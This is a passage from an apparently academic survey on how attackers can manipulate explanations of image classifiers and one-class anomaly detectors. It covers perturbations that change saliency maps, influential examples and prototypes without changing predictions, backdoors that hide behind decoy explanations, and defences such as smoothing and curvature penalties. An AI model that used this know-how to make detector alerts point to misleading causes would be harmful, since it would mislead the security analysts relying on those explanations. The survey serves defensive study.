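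Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of features. If the score is $g(w^\top x)$ and each feature can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the relative change in each component of the gradient can reach $\varepsilon\|w\|_1\, g''/g'$. When all weights are equal and $w$ has length 1, $\|w\|_1 = \sqrt{d}$, which is about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and about 11 for Kitsune's 115 statistics. In line with this, explanations of small CIFAR-10 images were more robust to attack than those of ImageNet photographs. But this effect cannot change the ranking of features, because it changes every component by the same factor. Reordering them requires a network with at least two units that respond to different combinations of features.

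They also point out that a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at one input, both before and after the attack, so the fragile part is the network. In the sine example, $(1, 2)$ likewise measures sensitivity correctly. It becomes unfaithful when an analyst reads it as each feature's share of the score, which is probably how most people would read a ranking attached to an alert.

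In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation. They perturbed each image to bring its explanation map close to a target map while keeping the network's output close to the original. In one case, the explanation of a dog photograph came to resemble that of a cat photograph, but the predicted class did not change. They tested six explanation methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on 100 ImageNet photographs each with the network VGG-16. The maps closely matched their targets, every prediction stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

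Their theory relates the attack to the surface on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it can turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply. For the normalised gradient $h$ and two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, $d_g$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. The parameter $\beta$ belongs to softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The bound can be very loose. In the additive sine example, the curvature is 40 and the distance along the surface is about 0.13, so the bound is 5.3, although two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart.

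A ReLU network's output consists of linear pieces, and its Hessian is zero inside each one, but this does not guarantee stable explanations. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the gradient is constant within a piece but can jump at the boundary. A perturbation that crosses a boundary can therefore change the explanation abruptly while the output changes only a little.

Other attackers target both the prediction and the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek describe backdoor attacks on image classifiers by Noppel and colleagues, which require access to the model. Once the backdoor is in place, a trigger pattern in the input changes the predicted class, and the explanation either changes to a decoy or stays as it was, which hides the attack. Perturbing the input alone may also achieve both aims. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the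 direction that most damages the prediction and the one that most damages the explanation, and concluded that the two can be orthogonal. Progress towards one aim therefore need not undo progress towards the other.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves a limit on such attacks for classifiers that take a vote over many random subsets of the features. An attacker who alters a few features can change only the votes of subsets that contain at least one of them. The altered features must therefore gain influence to flip the overall vote, and the method guarantees that a certain number of them appear among its top-ranked features. This guarantee would not help a one-class detector against evasion if the detector explains only its alerts, because a successful evasion raises no alert.

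In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) study how large a perturbation an explanation can provably withstand. They add random noise to an image many times and record how often each pixel ranks among the most important. If a pixel stays on the same side of the cut-off often enough, they can certify that no perturbation below a given size will change its status in the smoothed map. They tested twelve explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. They could certify almost no pixels for most gradient-based methods applied to the input pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which averages the classifier's outputs over many random masks, did best.

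Even the successful certificates cover only perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of such an image by 8 brightness levels gives a perturbation with a length of about 12, more than a hundred times that limit. We can therefore conclude little from the certificates about attacks of the size that Ghorbani and colleagues used.

### What carries over to an anomaly score

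All of these experiments used classifiers, but the Taylor argument also applies to any one-class detector with a differentiable score. How much a small perturbation can change the explanation depends on the curvature of that score.

For Deep SVDD, let $r = \phi_\omega(x) - c$ be the offset from the centre and $J$ the matrix of first derivatives of the network. Then

$$\nabla s = 2J^\top r, \qquad H = 2J^\top J + 2\sum_k r_k \nabla^2 \phi_{\omega,k}(x).$$

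The sum contains the network's curvature, weighted by the offset. The gradient also grows with the offset, so an extreme anomaly doesn't necessarily get a steadier explanation than a mild one. Deep SVDD therefore has the same weakness as a classifier with a similar network, at least in principle.

For a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2)$ and weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the gradient of the score by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. A wide kernel, with a small $\gamma$, therefore limits how much an attack can change the gradient. But far from the training data the gradient becomes very short, so even a small change can turn it in a new direction.

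In a plain autoencoder, the squared error of each feature serves as an attribution that needs no gradient. The gradient jumps at a kink in the network, but the reconstruction and its errors change continuously. An attacker may still shift error from one feature to another, but the attribution remains an exact breakdown of the total error. Explaining the total error with a gradient map instead loses this advantage and introduces the curvature problem.

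*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) describes an anomaly detector that provides both kinds of attribution and scores an input by projecting it onto many directions in feature space. One attribution weights each feature's distance from its median by how much that feature contributes to the directions that respond to the input. The other is the gradient of the score. As long as the same directions respond with similar weights, the first attribution should change roughly in proportion to the features, while the gradient can change direction where the score function curves. Attacking both attributions on the same alerts would be a good test of the mechanism.

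In the classifier experiments, Ghorbani and colleagues had to preserve the predicted class, and Dombrowski and colleagues kept all the class probabilities nearly constant. To preserve a detector's alert, an attacker only has to keep the score above the threshold and can raise it freely, which leaves more room for manipulation. But a detector for network traffic or machine data often has a hundred features, compared with over a hundred thousand values in a photograph. The features also depend on each other, which makes many perturbations impossible in practice.

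A classifier is also trained on examples of every class it explains, so training shapes the network around typical inputs, whereas a one-class detector explains its alerts in regions where it had little or no training data. The detector's curvature there might be higher or lower than near the normal data, and measuring it on normal inputs would not show which.

### LIME, SHAP and random variation

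According to *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), LIME and SHAP are now standard tools for interpreting security classifiers, but researchers dispute how reliable they are under perturbation. Neither method needs the model's gradients, which changes how an attack can work.

Exact SHAP replaces some of the input's features with background values, records how the score changes when one more feature returns to its real value, and averages these changes over all combinations. If a perturbation changes the score of each mixed input by at most $\eta$, each attribution changes by at most $2\eta$. A steep but shallow ripple therefore has little effect on SHAP. In the sine example with interaction, with zeros as the background, the SHAP attributions change from $(5.05, 0.05)$ to $(5, 0)$, whereas the integrated gradients attributions change to $(-5.05, 10.05)$.

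The explanation is vulnerable because it depends on the scores of all the mixed inputs. An attacker who keeps the real input's score steady may still change the mixtures' scores by much more. Like the substituted inputs in removal tests, the mixtures may be unlike anything in the normal data, so a one-class detector's scores for them can vary widely.

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* applies the method in two steps. It first selects the features with the largest reconstruction errors. For each of these, it then uses Kernel SHAP, a sampling-based approximation, to find which other features led to the wrong reconstruction. In the paper's example, a healthy 30-year-old man receives a large painkiller prescription. His age, lack of illness and recent earlier prescription led the autoencoder to reconstruct a smaller amount, while a recent car accident made the large amount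 more plausible. The analyst sees both the contributing and the offsetting features. In a trial at a car manufacturer, experts reviewed 114 suspicious warranty claims this way, and in more than 85% of them the first one to three features explained why the claim was unusual.

The method's first step is exact and its second is an estimate. An attacker could try to push a feature just below the selection cut-off, so that SHAP never examines it, or to alter the SHAP values of the features that remain. An analyst can guard against the first attack by checking the full list of errors, which requires no extra computation. The paper also reports a test that used SHAP to explain the total error directly, and in most cases the top features were the same as those with the largest errors.

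The paper's robustness test adds meaningless noise features to the data and measures how often they appear in the explanations. The paper reports that SHAP does better than LIME. This is useful evidence about irrelevant features, but the test has no attacker, and the noise does not adapt to the explainer. In a different experiment, seven of 5,000 artificial anomalies had an explanation with one feature missing, and a larger set of background data corrected all seven. These errors came from the explainer's set-up, but an evaluator who changed the background data along with the input could easily mistake them for the effect of an attack.

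Sampling also adds variation, so LIME, Kernel SHAP and LEMNA can give different results in two runs on the same input. Suppose one feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. The difference between one run before an attack and one run after it has a standard deviation of 0.42, even if the attack did nothing. A real shift of 0.2 would be indistinguishable from this noise. Averaging 100 runs on each side reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.042, which makes the shift clear. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but the fixed sample still has its own error, and an attacker who knows the seed can tailor the attack to that sample.

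The effect of ordinary measurement noise should be measured separately. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) describes a protocol for intrusion-detection classifiers, with a sample of 50 attacks and 50 benign cases. The protocol randomly perturbs nine continuous traffic statistics on a scale of 1% of their interquartile range, and keeps only perturbations that leave the class unchanged and the confidence similar. A study of adversarial change could use random perturbations like these as a control, provided they are as large as the attacker's.

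The owner of a model can also attack LIME and SHAP. Baniecki and Biecek describe how Slack and colleagues built classifiers that made biased decisions on real data but appeared unbiased on the artificial inputs that these explainers generate. An intruder who can only send traffic to a detector cannot do this. The defences against this attack are also poorly suited to anomaly detection. One of them uses an anomaly detector to find and discard abnormal artificial inputs. But nearly every informative input around an anomaly is abnormal, so a strict filter would discard most of what the explainer needs.

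### How far defences help

Smoothing is the easiest defence to apply because it doesn't change the trained model. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting explanations. In the additive sine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in $x_2$ shrinks the second feature's gradient after the attack from 2 to 0.27, so the first feature still ranks highest. LIME has a similar effect if it samples over a neighbourhood that wide. If the neighbourhood is much narrower, LIME recovers the gradient, including the ripple.

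Dombrowski and colleagues get much the same result without sampling. They compute the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a small $\beta$ instead of ReLU, and still use the original network for predictions. This lowers the curvature bound, and it brought manipulated maps back close to the originals. When they attacked the smoothed explanations directly, the maps matched the attacker's target much less closely than before. SmoothGrad offered similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

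Smoothing can make an explanation less faithful, though, because the explanation then describes a different function from the one that made the decision. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) shows the size of this gap in experiments comparing defences on the network ResNet-50 with a small set of photographs. Its sensitivity measure is the largest change in the attribution's direction found with a small perturbation, minus a penalty for changing the output. The measure is at most about 2, and lower is better.

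| Defence | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Softplus from the start of training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on curvature during training | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU after training, the attributions became perfectly stable, but the network's predictions were no better than chance. They used the altered network for both predictions and explanations, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues used theirs only for explanations. Even then, smoothing that strongly would produce explanations of a network that predicts at chance. A sensible check would be to run the smoothed copy as a detector and confirm that it gives the explained input a score similar to the original detector's.

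Training methods avoid this mismatch because the same network produces both the decision and the explanation. The curvature penalty made training about four times slower. The larger learning rate worked nearly as well without adding training time, because ordinary training with large steps tends to produce functions with less curvature. The vision transformer in the same study had a sensitivity of only 0.11 without any defence, so there was little for the remedies to improve. The same remedies often failed to help explanations that use a transformer's attention weights, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to how standard attention normalises those weights.

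A related approach, attribution regularisation, trains the network to keep its explanations constant under attack. Baniecki and Biecek trace it to Chen and colleagues, who applied it to integrated gradients, and report that a later version also made the predictions more robust. However, its objective rewards stability, and a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region, as *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out. For example, Anani and colleagues found that gradient maps at the last layer of ResNet-18 were among the easiest to certify, yet they consisted of an almost constant grid that located the right object no better than chance.

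Averaging several explainers works as a defense when the attacker has targeted only one of them. Baniecki and Biecek report that Rieger and Hansen tested this on image classifiers and found that the average stayed close to the original explanation. If four methods have equal weight and only one map shifts, the average moves by a quarter as much. But attacks on one gradient-based method often fool others too, so four methods that share the same gradients may provide little more protection than one. An adaptive attacker can also target the average. A combination of methods that work differently, such as an autoencoder's errors, SHAP and a smoothed gradient, would probably be harder to fool, and the analyst could treat strong disagreement between them as a warning.

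For a one-class detector, all these defences have to work on anomalies even though none were used in training. A curvature penalty computed on normal training data smooths the score near that data, but the explanations that matter are for inputs further away. Engineers also have to choose the strength of the smoothing or the penalty with few or no anomalies to test it on. Artificial anomalies could help with both problems, but a defence tuned on them might fail on kinds of anomaly that nobody simulated.

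## Do explanations by example hold up better?

An explanation by example shows the past input closest to an anomaly. Finding that input doesn't require a gradient, so an attack that changes only the gradient's direction does not affect the explanation. But a small change to the input can change which example is closest. How much this matters depends on whether the explanation uses one example or a weighted mixture, and on whether the detector compares raw inputs or a neural network's internal representations of them.

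### How a one-class SVM's score divides among examples

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, start from the weighted sum of similarities in the OC-SVM score,

$$g(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, k(\|x - u_j\|),$$

where the $u_j$ are the support vectors and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. The sum is large for typical inputs and small for anomalies.

They argue that recognising a normal input and recognising an anomaly are different kinds of decision. A detector trained on pictures of airplanes can accept a new picture if it resembles any one of the stored airplanes. Recognising anomalies the same way would take exponentially many templates, one for every possible picture without an airplane. It is far easier to check that none of the stored airplanes match, which is true when even the nearest support vector is far away.

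For a normal input, the quantity to explain is therefore a pool of similarities, which $g(x)$ already provides. Each support vector's share is its own term, $\alpha_j k(\|x - u_j\|)$, and the explanation does not divide these shares further among the input features. Kauffmann and colleagues justify this with an input that coincides with the only support vector. Similarity falls off equally in every direction from that point, so no feature matters more than another, but the support vector clearly accounts for the result.

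For an anomaly they use $o(x) = -\log g(x)$, because $g$ flattens out near zero far from the data, while the degree of anomaly should keep growing. The logarithm doesn't change which inputs raise an alert, since it only reverses their order. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sigma$, the computation has two layers:

$$h_j = \frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\alpha_j, \qquad o = -\log\sum_j e^{-h_j}.$$

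The first layer measures distances and the second takes their soft minimum. The method then works backwards through the layers. Kauffmann and colleagues call it a deep Taylor decomposition, because it expands the output around a point where the output is zero. The first step divides the score among the support vectors:

$$R_j = p_j\, o(x), \qquad p_j = \frac{\alpha_j k(\|x-u_j\|)}{\sum_l \alpha_l k(\|x-u_l\|)}.$$

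The second step uses integrated gradients, which have an exact formula here. The formula removes any part of each support vector's relevance that does not depend on the distance, then divides the rest among the features in proportion to their squared differences from that support vector. Summing these shares over all support vectors gives the feature attribution.

The second step matters because a very distant anomaly is roughly equally far from all the support vectors. An analyst learns little from knowing which one is closest, but a lot from the anomaly's distance and direction from the data. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore recommend using support vectors to explain normal inputs and features to explain anomalies. By this argument, a list of examples is less informative than features for explaining an extreme alert, even if the list is perfectly stable.

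The decomposition also offers one way to explain anomalies that consist of something missing. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a detector on neutral online comments, recording only which words occurred in each, and applied it to comments containing personal attacks. In one hostile comment, the most relevant words included "idiot", but absent words such as "the" and "of" also received relevance, because lacking a common word also makes a comment differ from the support vectors.

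### A removal test suited to anomalies

To compare explanation methods, Kauffmann and colleagues used pixel-flipping, a removal test for images. They avoided the usual problem with deletion by leaving the image unchanged and setting each removed pixel's differences from all the support vectors to zero. Once they have done this for every pixel, the detector must score the input as normal. No real image could match every support vector at once, but the score can still be computed.

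The decomposition was compared with several simpler methods on a detector trained on 30,000 small patches of CIFAR-10 images. These included sensitivity analysis, which squares the partial derivatives of the score, and a method that attributes the anomaly to the squared differences from the nearest support vector. The decomposition lowered the score fastest, and the nearest-support-vector method gave a more complete explanation than sensitivity analysis did. Sensitivity analysis fails at a point between two clusters where the anomaly score peaks, because the gradient there is zero and every feature gets zero relevance even though the input is highly anomalous.

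This is good evidence against treating a gradient as an explanation of the score. It is weaker evidence for the decomposition, because the test removes the same differences that the decomposition uses to distribute relevance. Kauffmann and colleagues also describe their explanations as more robust than the two simpler methods, but they did not test this with an adversarial attack.

### When the nearest example switches

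They do point out that the nearest-neighbour explanation is discontinuous. Suppose a detector has two support vectors, at (0, 0) and (3, 3), and receives the input (3.1, 0). The closer support vector is (3, 3), and the squared differences from it are (0.01, 9), so the explanation attributes the anomaly almost entirely to the second feature. If an attacker moves the input to (2.9, 0), the closer support vector becomes (0, 0) and the squared differences become (8.41, 0). The explanation now attributes the anomaly entirely to the first feature, although the squared distance to the nearest support vector only changed from 9.01 to 8.41.

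The decomposition uses both support vectors and weights them by $p_j$. With equal coefficients and a Gaussian kernel, the effect of the same attack depends on the bandwidth:

| Explanation | Weight on (0, 0) | First feature's share of the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest support vector only | 0 to 1 | 0.1% to 100% |
| Decomposition, bandwidth 3 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 50% to 50% |
| Decomposition, bandwidth 0.5 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 24% to 76% |

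A general formula explains the difference. When a perturbation $\delta$ moves the input, the relative weight of two support vectors changes by

$$\Delta \log\frac{p_j}{p_l} = \frac{\delta^\top (u_j - u_l)}{\sigma^2},$$

which is at most $\varepsilon\|u_j - u_l\|/\sigma^2$ for a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$. In the example, the attack multiplies the ratio of the weights by 1.07 at bandwidth 3 and by 11 at bandwidth 0.5. The input $x$ does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for an extreme anomaly as for a mild one. This is a real advantage over the direction of the gradient, which can turn easily where the gradient is short.

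The advantage depends on a wide kernel, but a wide kernel spreads the weight over so many examples that a short list of them cannot account for the score. In experiments on large images, Kauffmann and colleagues set the bandwidth of the exponential kernels so low that about 90% of training points were more than one bandwidth from their nearest neighbour. With a bandwidth this small, the soft explanation can behave much like the hard one, and for exponential kernels the two performed increasingly alike in pixel-flipping. An alternative is the t-Student kernel, which falls off more slowly with distance. In its simplest form, with a weight proportional to $1/(1+\|x-u_j\|^2)$, the attack in the example moves the weight on (0, 0) only from 0.485 to 0.515, and the weights become steadier as the input moves further from the data.

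The jump can return if the system displays only the top example. Even at bandwidth 3, the two support vectors swap order, so an analyst would see a complete change. Showing the weights, or at least marking near ties, would avoid this. The same jump can affect any method that uses a single training example as its reference, including a baseline that Han and colleagues compared with DeepAID.

A switch like this isn't always a failure of faithfulness. If a detector's score is the distance to the nearest training point, then the nearest point is a faithful explanation before and after the attack, because the detector did change the point it used. But for a support vector machine with a wide kernel, showing only the nearest support vector was already unfaithful before the attack, because it left out half of the score.

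### Attacks on influential training examples

The same formula holds if the detector compares a network's representations $\phi(x)$ instead of raw inputs, with $\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)$ in place of $\delta$. A network can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the representation, and then even a wide kernel offers little protection. The known attacks on example-based explanations target classifiers that use such representations.

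Influence functions explain a prediction by estimating how much each training example affected it. For a training example $z_i$ and an explained input $z$, the influence is

$$I(z_i, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, and $H_\theta$ is the curvature of the average training loss. These gradients describe how the loss responds to the weights, whereas a saliency map uses gradients with respect to the input. Only the first factor depends on the input that the analyst wants to understand.

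Ghorbani and colleagues tested this method on a network that tells roses from sunflowers. They trained only its last layer, on 1,000 images, and it classified 97.5% of validation images correctly. They designed their attack to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images without changing the prediction. They attacked 200 test images, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the network classified a sunflower more confidently after the attack, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses.

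Random noise of about 10 brightness levels did far less damage, lowering the rank correlation of the influences only to 0.8. This makes the result clearer than the one for pixel rankings, where noise alone had removed most of the top pixels. The weak point is probably the network's representation, because with only the last layer trained, the input affects the ranking of training images almost entirely through the frozen layers' output.

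### Attacks on prototypes

Prototype networks use the examples themselves to make the decision, so there is no separate explainer that could be unfaithful to the model. PrototypeDL, for instance, encodes an image, measures its distance to 15 learned prototypes, and computes the class from those distances with fixed weights. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked such a network trained on handwritten digits. They tried to move each digit away from the prototypes of its own class and towards those of other classes without changing the predicted class.

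One image of a 2 was originally at a distance of 0.23 from the nearest prototype, also a 2. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, and the two prototypes of a 2 were at 1.12 and 1.29, but the network still classified the image as a 2. The nearest prototype changed to a wrong digit in four of the five examples the paper lists, and the fifth, a 7, stayed closest to a 7. Across the test set, attacked digits were on average about as far from the prototypes of their own class as from those of the closest other class. The allowed perturbation was large, though, at 0.3 per pixel, or nearly a third of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

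The predicted class can stay the same because the last layer uses all 15 distances, not just the smallest. The complete list of distances and weights is still an exact account of the decision. The short version, "this looks like a 0, so it is a 2", fails just as a single support vector fails to account for a soft minimum.

PrototypeDL also passes the stability test that its type of model was designed to meet. The test compares changes in the weights with changes in the distances to the prototypes, and PrototypeDL gets a perfect score because its weights never change, even though the attack changes the distances. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the step from input to distances robust, and suggest adversarial training or a limit on how fast the distances can change.

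Some researchers blame fragile explanations on a gap between the model and its explanation. Vadillo and colleagues ask whether this would apply to a model trained to predict and explain together. PrototypeDL has no such gap, but its explanations were still easy to change. Building the explanation into the model therefore removes one source of unfaithfulness but does not by itself make the explanation stable.

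### Neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the training examples whose representations are closest to the input's at every layer of a classifier, not only the last. These neighbours serve as the explanation. If many of them belong to a class other than the predicted one, the prediction has little support in the training data and receives low credibility.

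They illustrate this with a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard network classified as basketball. The closest training images showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air, which suggested that the ball influenced the prediction. When they cropped the ball out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the closest training images showed tennis players on grass. This supports the explanation, although cropping also changed the rest of the picture somewhat.

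On adversarial inputs, the neighbours' classes tend to differ between layers. Many neighbours in the early layers still belong to the input's true class, and the wrong class becomes dominant only in later layers. Using 75 neighbours per layer for traffic signs, Papernot and McDaniel found that the early neighbours of attacked images came from more classes than those of clean images. These differences between layers can help correct the prediction, but how much they help depends on the attack. For handwritten digits under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small effective perturbation, accuracy rose from 0.7% for the plain network to 94.4%. Under an attack that takes repeated steps within a fixed perturbation budget, it rose only from 0.7% to 16.8%. Most of the remaining errors had low credibility, so a user could have treated them as suspect.

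Papernot and McDaniel had more success with an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows the training data tries to make an input's early representation match that of an image from another class. This succeeded for 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of photographed house numbers. Many of the successful images had become ambiguous or visibly showed the wrong digit, which suggests that changing an input's early neighbours requires changing what the image depicts. But they tried only one way of choosing the image to imitate, so a better attacker might need smaller changes.

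All these attacks aimed to change the predicted class, so they show how neighbours change during evasion, when that change in part accurately reflects what happened inside the network. They do not test whether an attacker could keep the class and change only the neighbours, the way Ghorbani and colleagues kept the class and changed the influential examples.

Credibility also resembles an anomaly score. When a digit classifier was given images of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's own confidence averaged 33%. However, the method relies on class labels, which a one-class detector lacks because all its training examples are normal. A version for one-class detectors could instead check whether different layers yield the same training examples, or whether the distances to those examples are unusually large. Either check would need its own adversarial test.

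### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly turned to attackers who have more access than the ability to alter an input. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with image patches from photographs of cars. The classifier still recognised bird species with 85% accuracy, but its explanations compared birds with cars. Two patches can be close in the network's representation without looking alike to a person. An analyst who sees two patches that do look alike may also wrongly assume that the network matched them because of that resemblance.

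They also planted backdoors like those of Noppel and colleagues in a prototype network that classifies skin lesions. With a simple backdoor, one of the displayed prototypes highlighted the trigger, so a careful reader could have discovered the attack. They then built versions that kept the original explanation or replaced it with a decoy. A faithful explanation can expose an attack, but someone with access to training can remove that protection.

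Input attacks still succeed against the predictions of prototype models. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) examines the hypothesis that these models are harder to attack because the attacker would also have to manipulate the explanation. It reports that, by accuracy alone, a prototype model trained on ballot images was as vulnerable as ordinary models. An attacker who only wants a wrong prediction can ignore the explanation, so the explanation helps only if someone reads it. The study did not measure whether the explanations of the misread ballots would have looked suspicious.

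*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) offers a possible remedy for the short version of a prototype explanation by constructing explanations that are sufficient to guarantee the prediction. Under that rule, "the nearest prototype is a 0" could not explain a prediction of class 2. The guarantee concerns only faithfulness, so a slight change to the input could still change which prototypes the explanation includes.

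Work on influential training examples has focused on changes to the training data. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) calculates how far an example's influence could move if the training data shifted slightly. When it measured that shift by Euclidean distance, it could not certify that any pair of examples would keep its order of influence. This does not mean that every pair would swap. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) examines participants in shared training who manipulate the credit they receive, and notes that the literature has rarely considered them.

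There appears to be no published adversarial test of example-based explanations for a one-class detector, at least among preprints from 2025 and 2026. For Deep SVDD, one could still define a training example's influence on the anomaly score by replacing the first gradient in the influence formula with the gradient of the score. That gradient depends on the network's representation of the input, so an attack like the one on the sunflowers should be possible in principle. How large a perturbation it would need is unknown.

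A test would also need a different measure of success. When the examples offered to explain a sunflower are roses, anyone can see that something is wrong. A one-class detector's examples are all normal, so if an attack replaces one stretch of ordinary camera traffic with another, the analyst has no such clue. Counting how many examples stay on the list could also exaggerate the damage, because an attack may replace one example with a nearly identical one without changing what the analyst learns. It would be better to measure how much the differences between the input and the examples change, since the analyst uses those differences to decide what is abnormal.

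## What happens when the anomaly map is itself the explanation?

Some image detectors show an analyst where on a product the defect lies, which a list of similar training images does not. These detectors compute a grid of local scores and then combine them into one anomaly score, so an analyst who views the grid sees the same scores that set off the alert. An attacker has no separate explainer to mislead, but can still try to change the scores.

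### How FCDD turns a map into a score

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, developed Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD) from Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD's network turns an image into a single vector, which no longer has a layout that matches the picture. FCDD uses only convolutional and pooling layers. Each output of such a network depends on one patch of the input, called its receptive field, and the outputs keep the same arrangement as the patches. The network $\phi$ therefore turns an image $X$ into a smaller grid of $u \times v$ cells, and each cell gets the local score

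$$A(X) = \sqrt{\phi(X)^2 + 1} - 1.$$

Each cell's value in the anomaly map $A(X)$ is zero when the network's output for that cell is zero and grows almost linearly when the output is large. The anomaly score is the sum of all the cells, $\|A(X)\|_1$.

Training minimises the average over all images of

$$(1-y)\,\frac{\|A(X)\|_1}{uv} \;-\; y\,\log\!\left(1 - e^{-\|A(X)\|_1/(uv)}\right),$$

where $y$ is 0 for a normal image and 1 for an anomaly. The first term pushes the total down for normal images and the second pushes it up for anomalies. FCDD therefore needs some anomalies to train on, but they can be artificial. For everyday photographs, Liznerski and colleagues used random images from other collections. For industrial products, they added coloured blobs to normal images, which they call confetti noise.

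The grid is coarser than the photograph, so FCDD enlarges it to full size. It places a Gaussian spot at the centre of each cell's receptive field, scales the spot by the cell's score, and adds the spots together. The spots are Gaussian because a pixel's influence on a cell fades towards the edge of the receptive field.

Making the map part of the detector reduced accuracy only slightly. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is guessing. On CIFAR-10, FCDD had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for a similar detector without a map and 0.59 for an autoencoder. On ImageNet, FCDD scored 0.94 and the detector without a map scored 0.97. Liznerski and colleagues also tested localisation on MVTec-AD, which contains photographs of fifteen kinds of industrial product and material in which people have marked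 the defects. On this test, where the AUC compares defective pixels with normal ones, FCDD scored 0.92 and the better of two autoencoders scored 0.86. Adding one real, marked defect of each type to the training data, three to eight images per product, raised FCDD's score to 0.96.

Bertoldo and Decencière (2022), in *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, repeated most of these experiments with the original code. Their result for each individual class was within two percentage points of the published one, though they could not complete the ImageNet experiment. They were less convinced that FCDD set a new state of the art in localisation. One earlier method had a better average rank across the fifteen products, and at least five later papers claimed AUCs above 0.98. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists FCDD at 0.96 and a later detector, FastFlow, at 0.985, but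 the FCDD figure is for the version trained on real defects.

Bertoldo and Decencière also point out a weakness in the training, which labels a whole image with confetti as anomalous although most of its pixels are normal. The objective includes only the image's total score, so it doesn't specify where in the image that score should come from.

### The watermark in the corner

About a fifth of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC dataset have a watermark in the lower left corner, and earlier research had found a classifier that recognised horses by it. Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD with horses as the anomalous class and ImageNet photographs as normal. In some of the resulting maps, the watermark scored high and the rest of the picture, including the horse, scored low. Bars, grids and fences also scored high, probably because many of the horses were jumping over obstacles or standing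 in enclosures. Bertoldo and Decencière saw similar maps when they repeated the experiment.

A post-hoc explanation would not show whether the explainer or the detector had picked out the watermark. In FCDD, the cells over the watermark are terms in the score, so the detector must have relied on that part of the picture. The maps are therefore faithful even though they miss the horse. However, this detector saw labelled horses in training, which makes it much like a classifier. A detector trained only on normal images could not have learned that watermarks go with horses, though it might still flag a watermark as unusual.

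### What an additive map guarantees

Suppose a detector has an anomaly map of four cells and raises an alert when its score, the sum of the cells, exceeds 7. A defect in the first cell gives the map (6, 1, 1, 0) and a score of 8.

An attacker could hide the defect by lowering the first cell to 1, but the score would then fall to 3 and the alert would disappear. To keep the alert, the attacker also has to raise the other cells by more than 4 in total, for example to get (1, 1, 1, 5). This map has the same score as the original but highlights the wrong corner. With an additive map, an attacker therefore can't erase the reason for an alert and keep the alert without raising other cells.

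This protection weakens when the score is well above the threshold. If two defects give the map (6, 6, 1, 0), lowering the second cell to 1 leaves a score of 8, so the attacker can remove one defect from the map without adding a decoy. The attacker may not even need to hide a defect. Raising the last cell of the original map to 7 gives (6, 1, 1, 7), which ranks the decoy first and raises the score to 15. The higher score doesn't hinder an explanation attack, which only has to keep the alert in place.

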